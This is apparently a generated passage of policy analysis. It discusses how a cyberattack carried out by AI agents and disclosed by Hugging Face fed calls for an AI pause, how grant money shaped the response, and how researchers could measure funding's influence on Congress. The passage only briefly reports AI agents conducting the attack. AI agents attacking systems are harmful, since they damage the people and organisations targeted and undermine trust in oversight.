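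The cyberattack could have led only to calls for better security, as most cyberattacks do, but years of arguments about loss of control gave people a reason to see it as an early warning and conclude that AI should slow down. Representative Greg Casar, for example, had come to take the risk of extinction seriously before the attack, after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky.

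Money mattered most in preparing people to respond to the attack. Grants had already paid for investigators who could explain what the agents did and for organisations that could support a letter or brief Congress. Without them, the attack might have remained a story about computer security. But this effect is easy to overstate, since Hugging Face itself disclosed the attack and the employees who signed the letter already worked at the companies.

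Researchers could separate these influences better than anyone has so far. They could randomly show people an account of the attack, an argument for a pause, or both, then measure support for a pause and how much it would affect their vote. They could also compare countries that received the same news. If legislators in countries with few funded groups showed as much interest in a pause as legislators elsewhere, money would look less important. Grant records could show whether donors increased their spending before the attack or only after it.

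Researchers could test whether the election money influenced votes in the new Congress. They could compare members who narrowly won with help from either network with similar members who received none, using their votes on audits, state pre-emption and emergency powers. They would have to account for members' earlier votes, because both networks chose candidates who seemed likely to agree with them.
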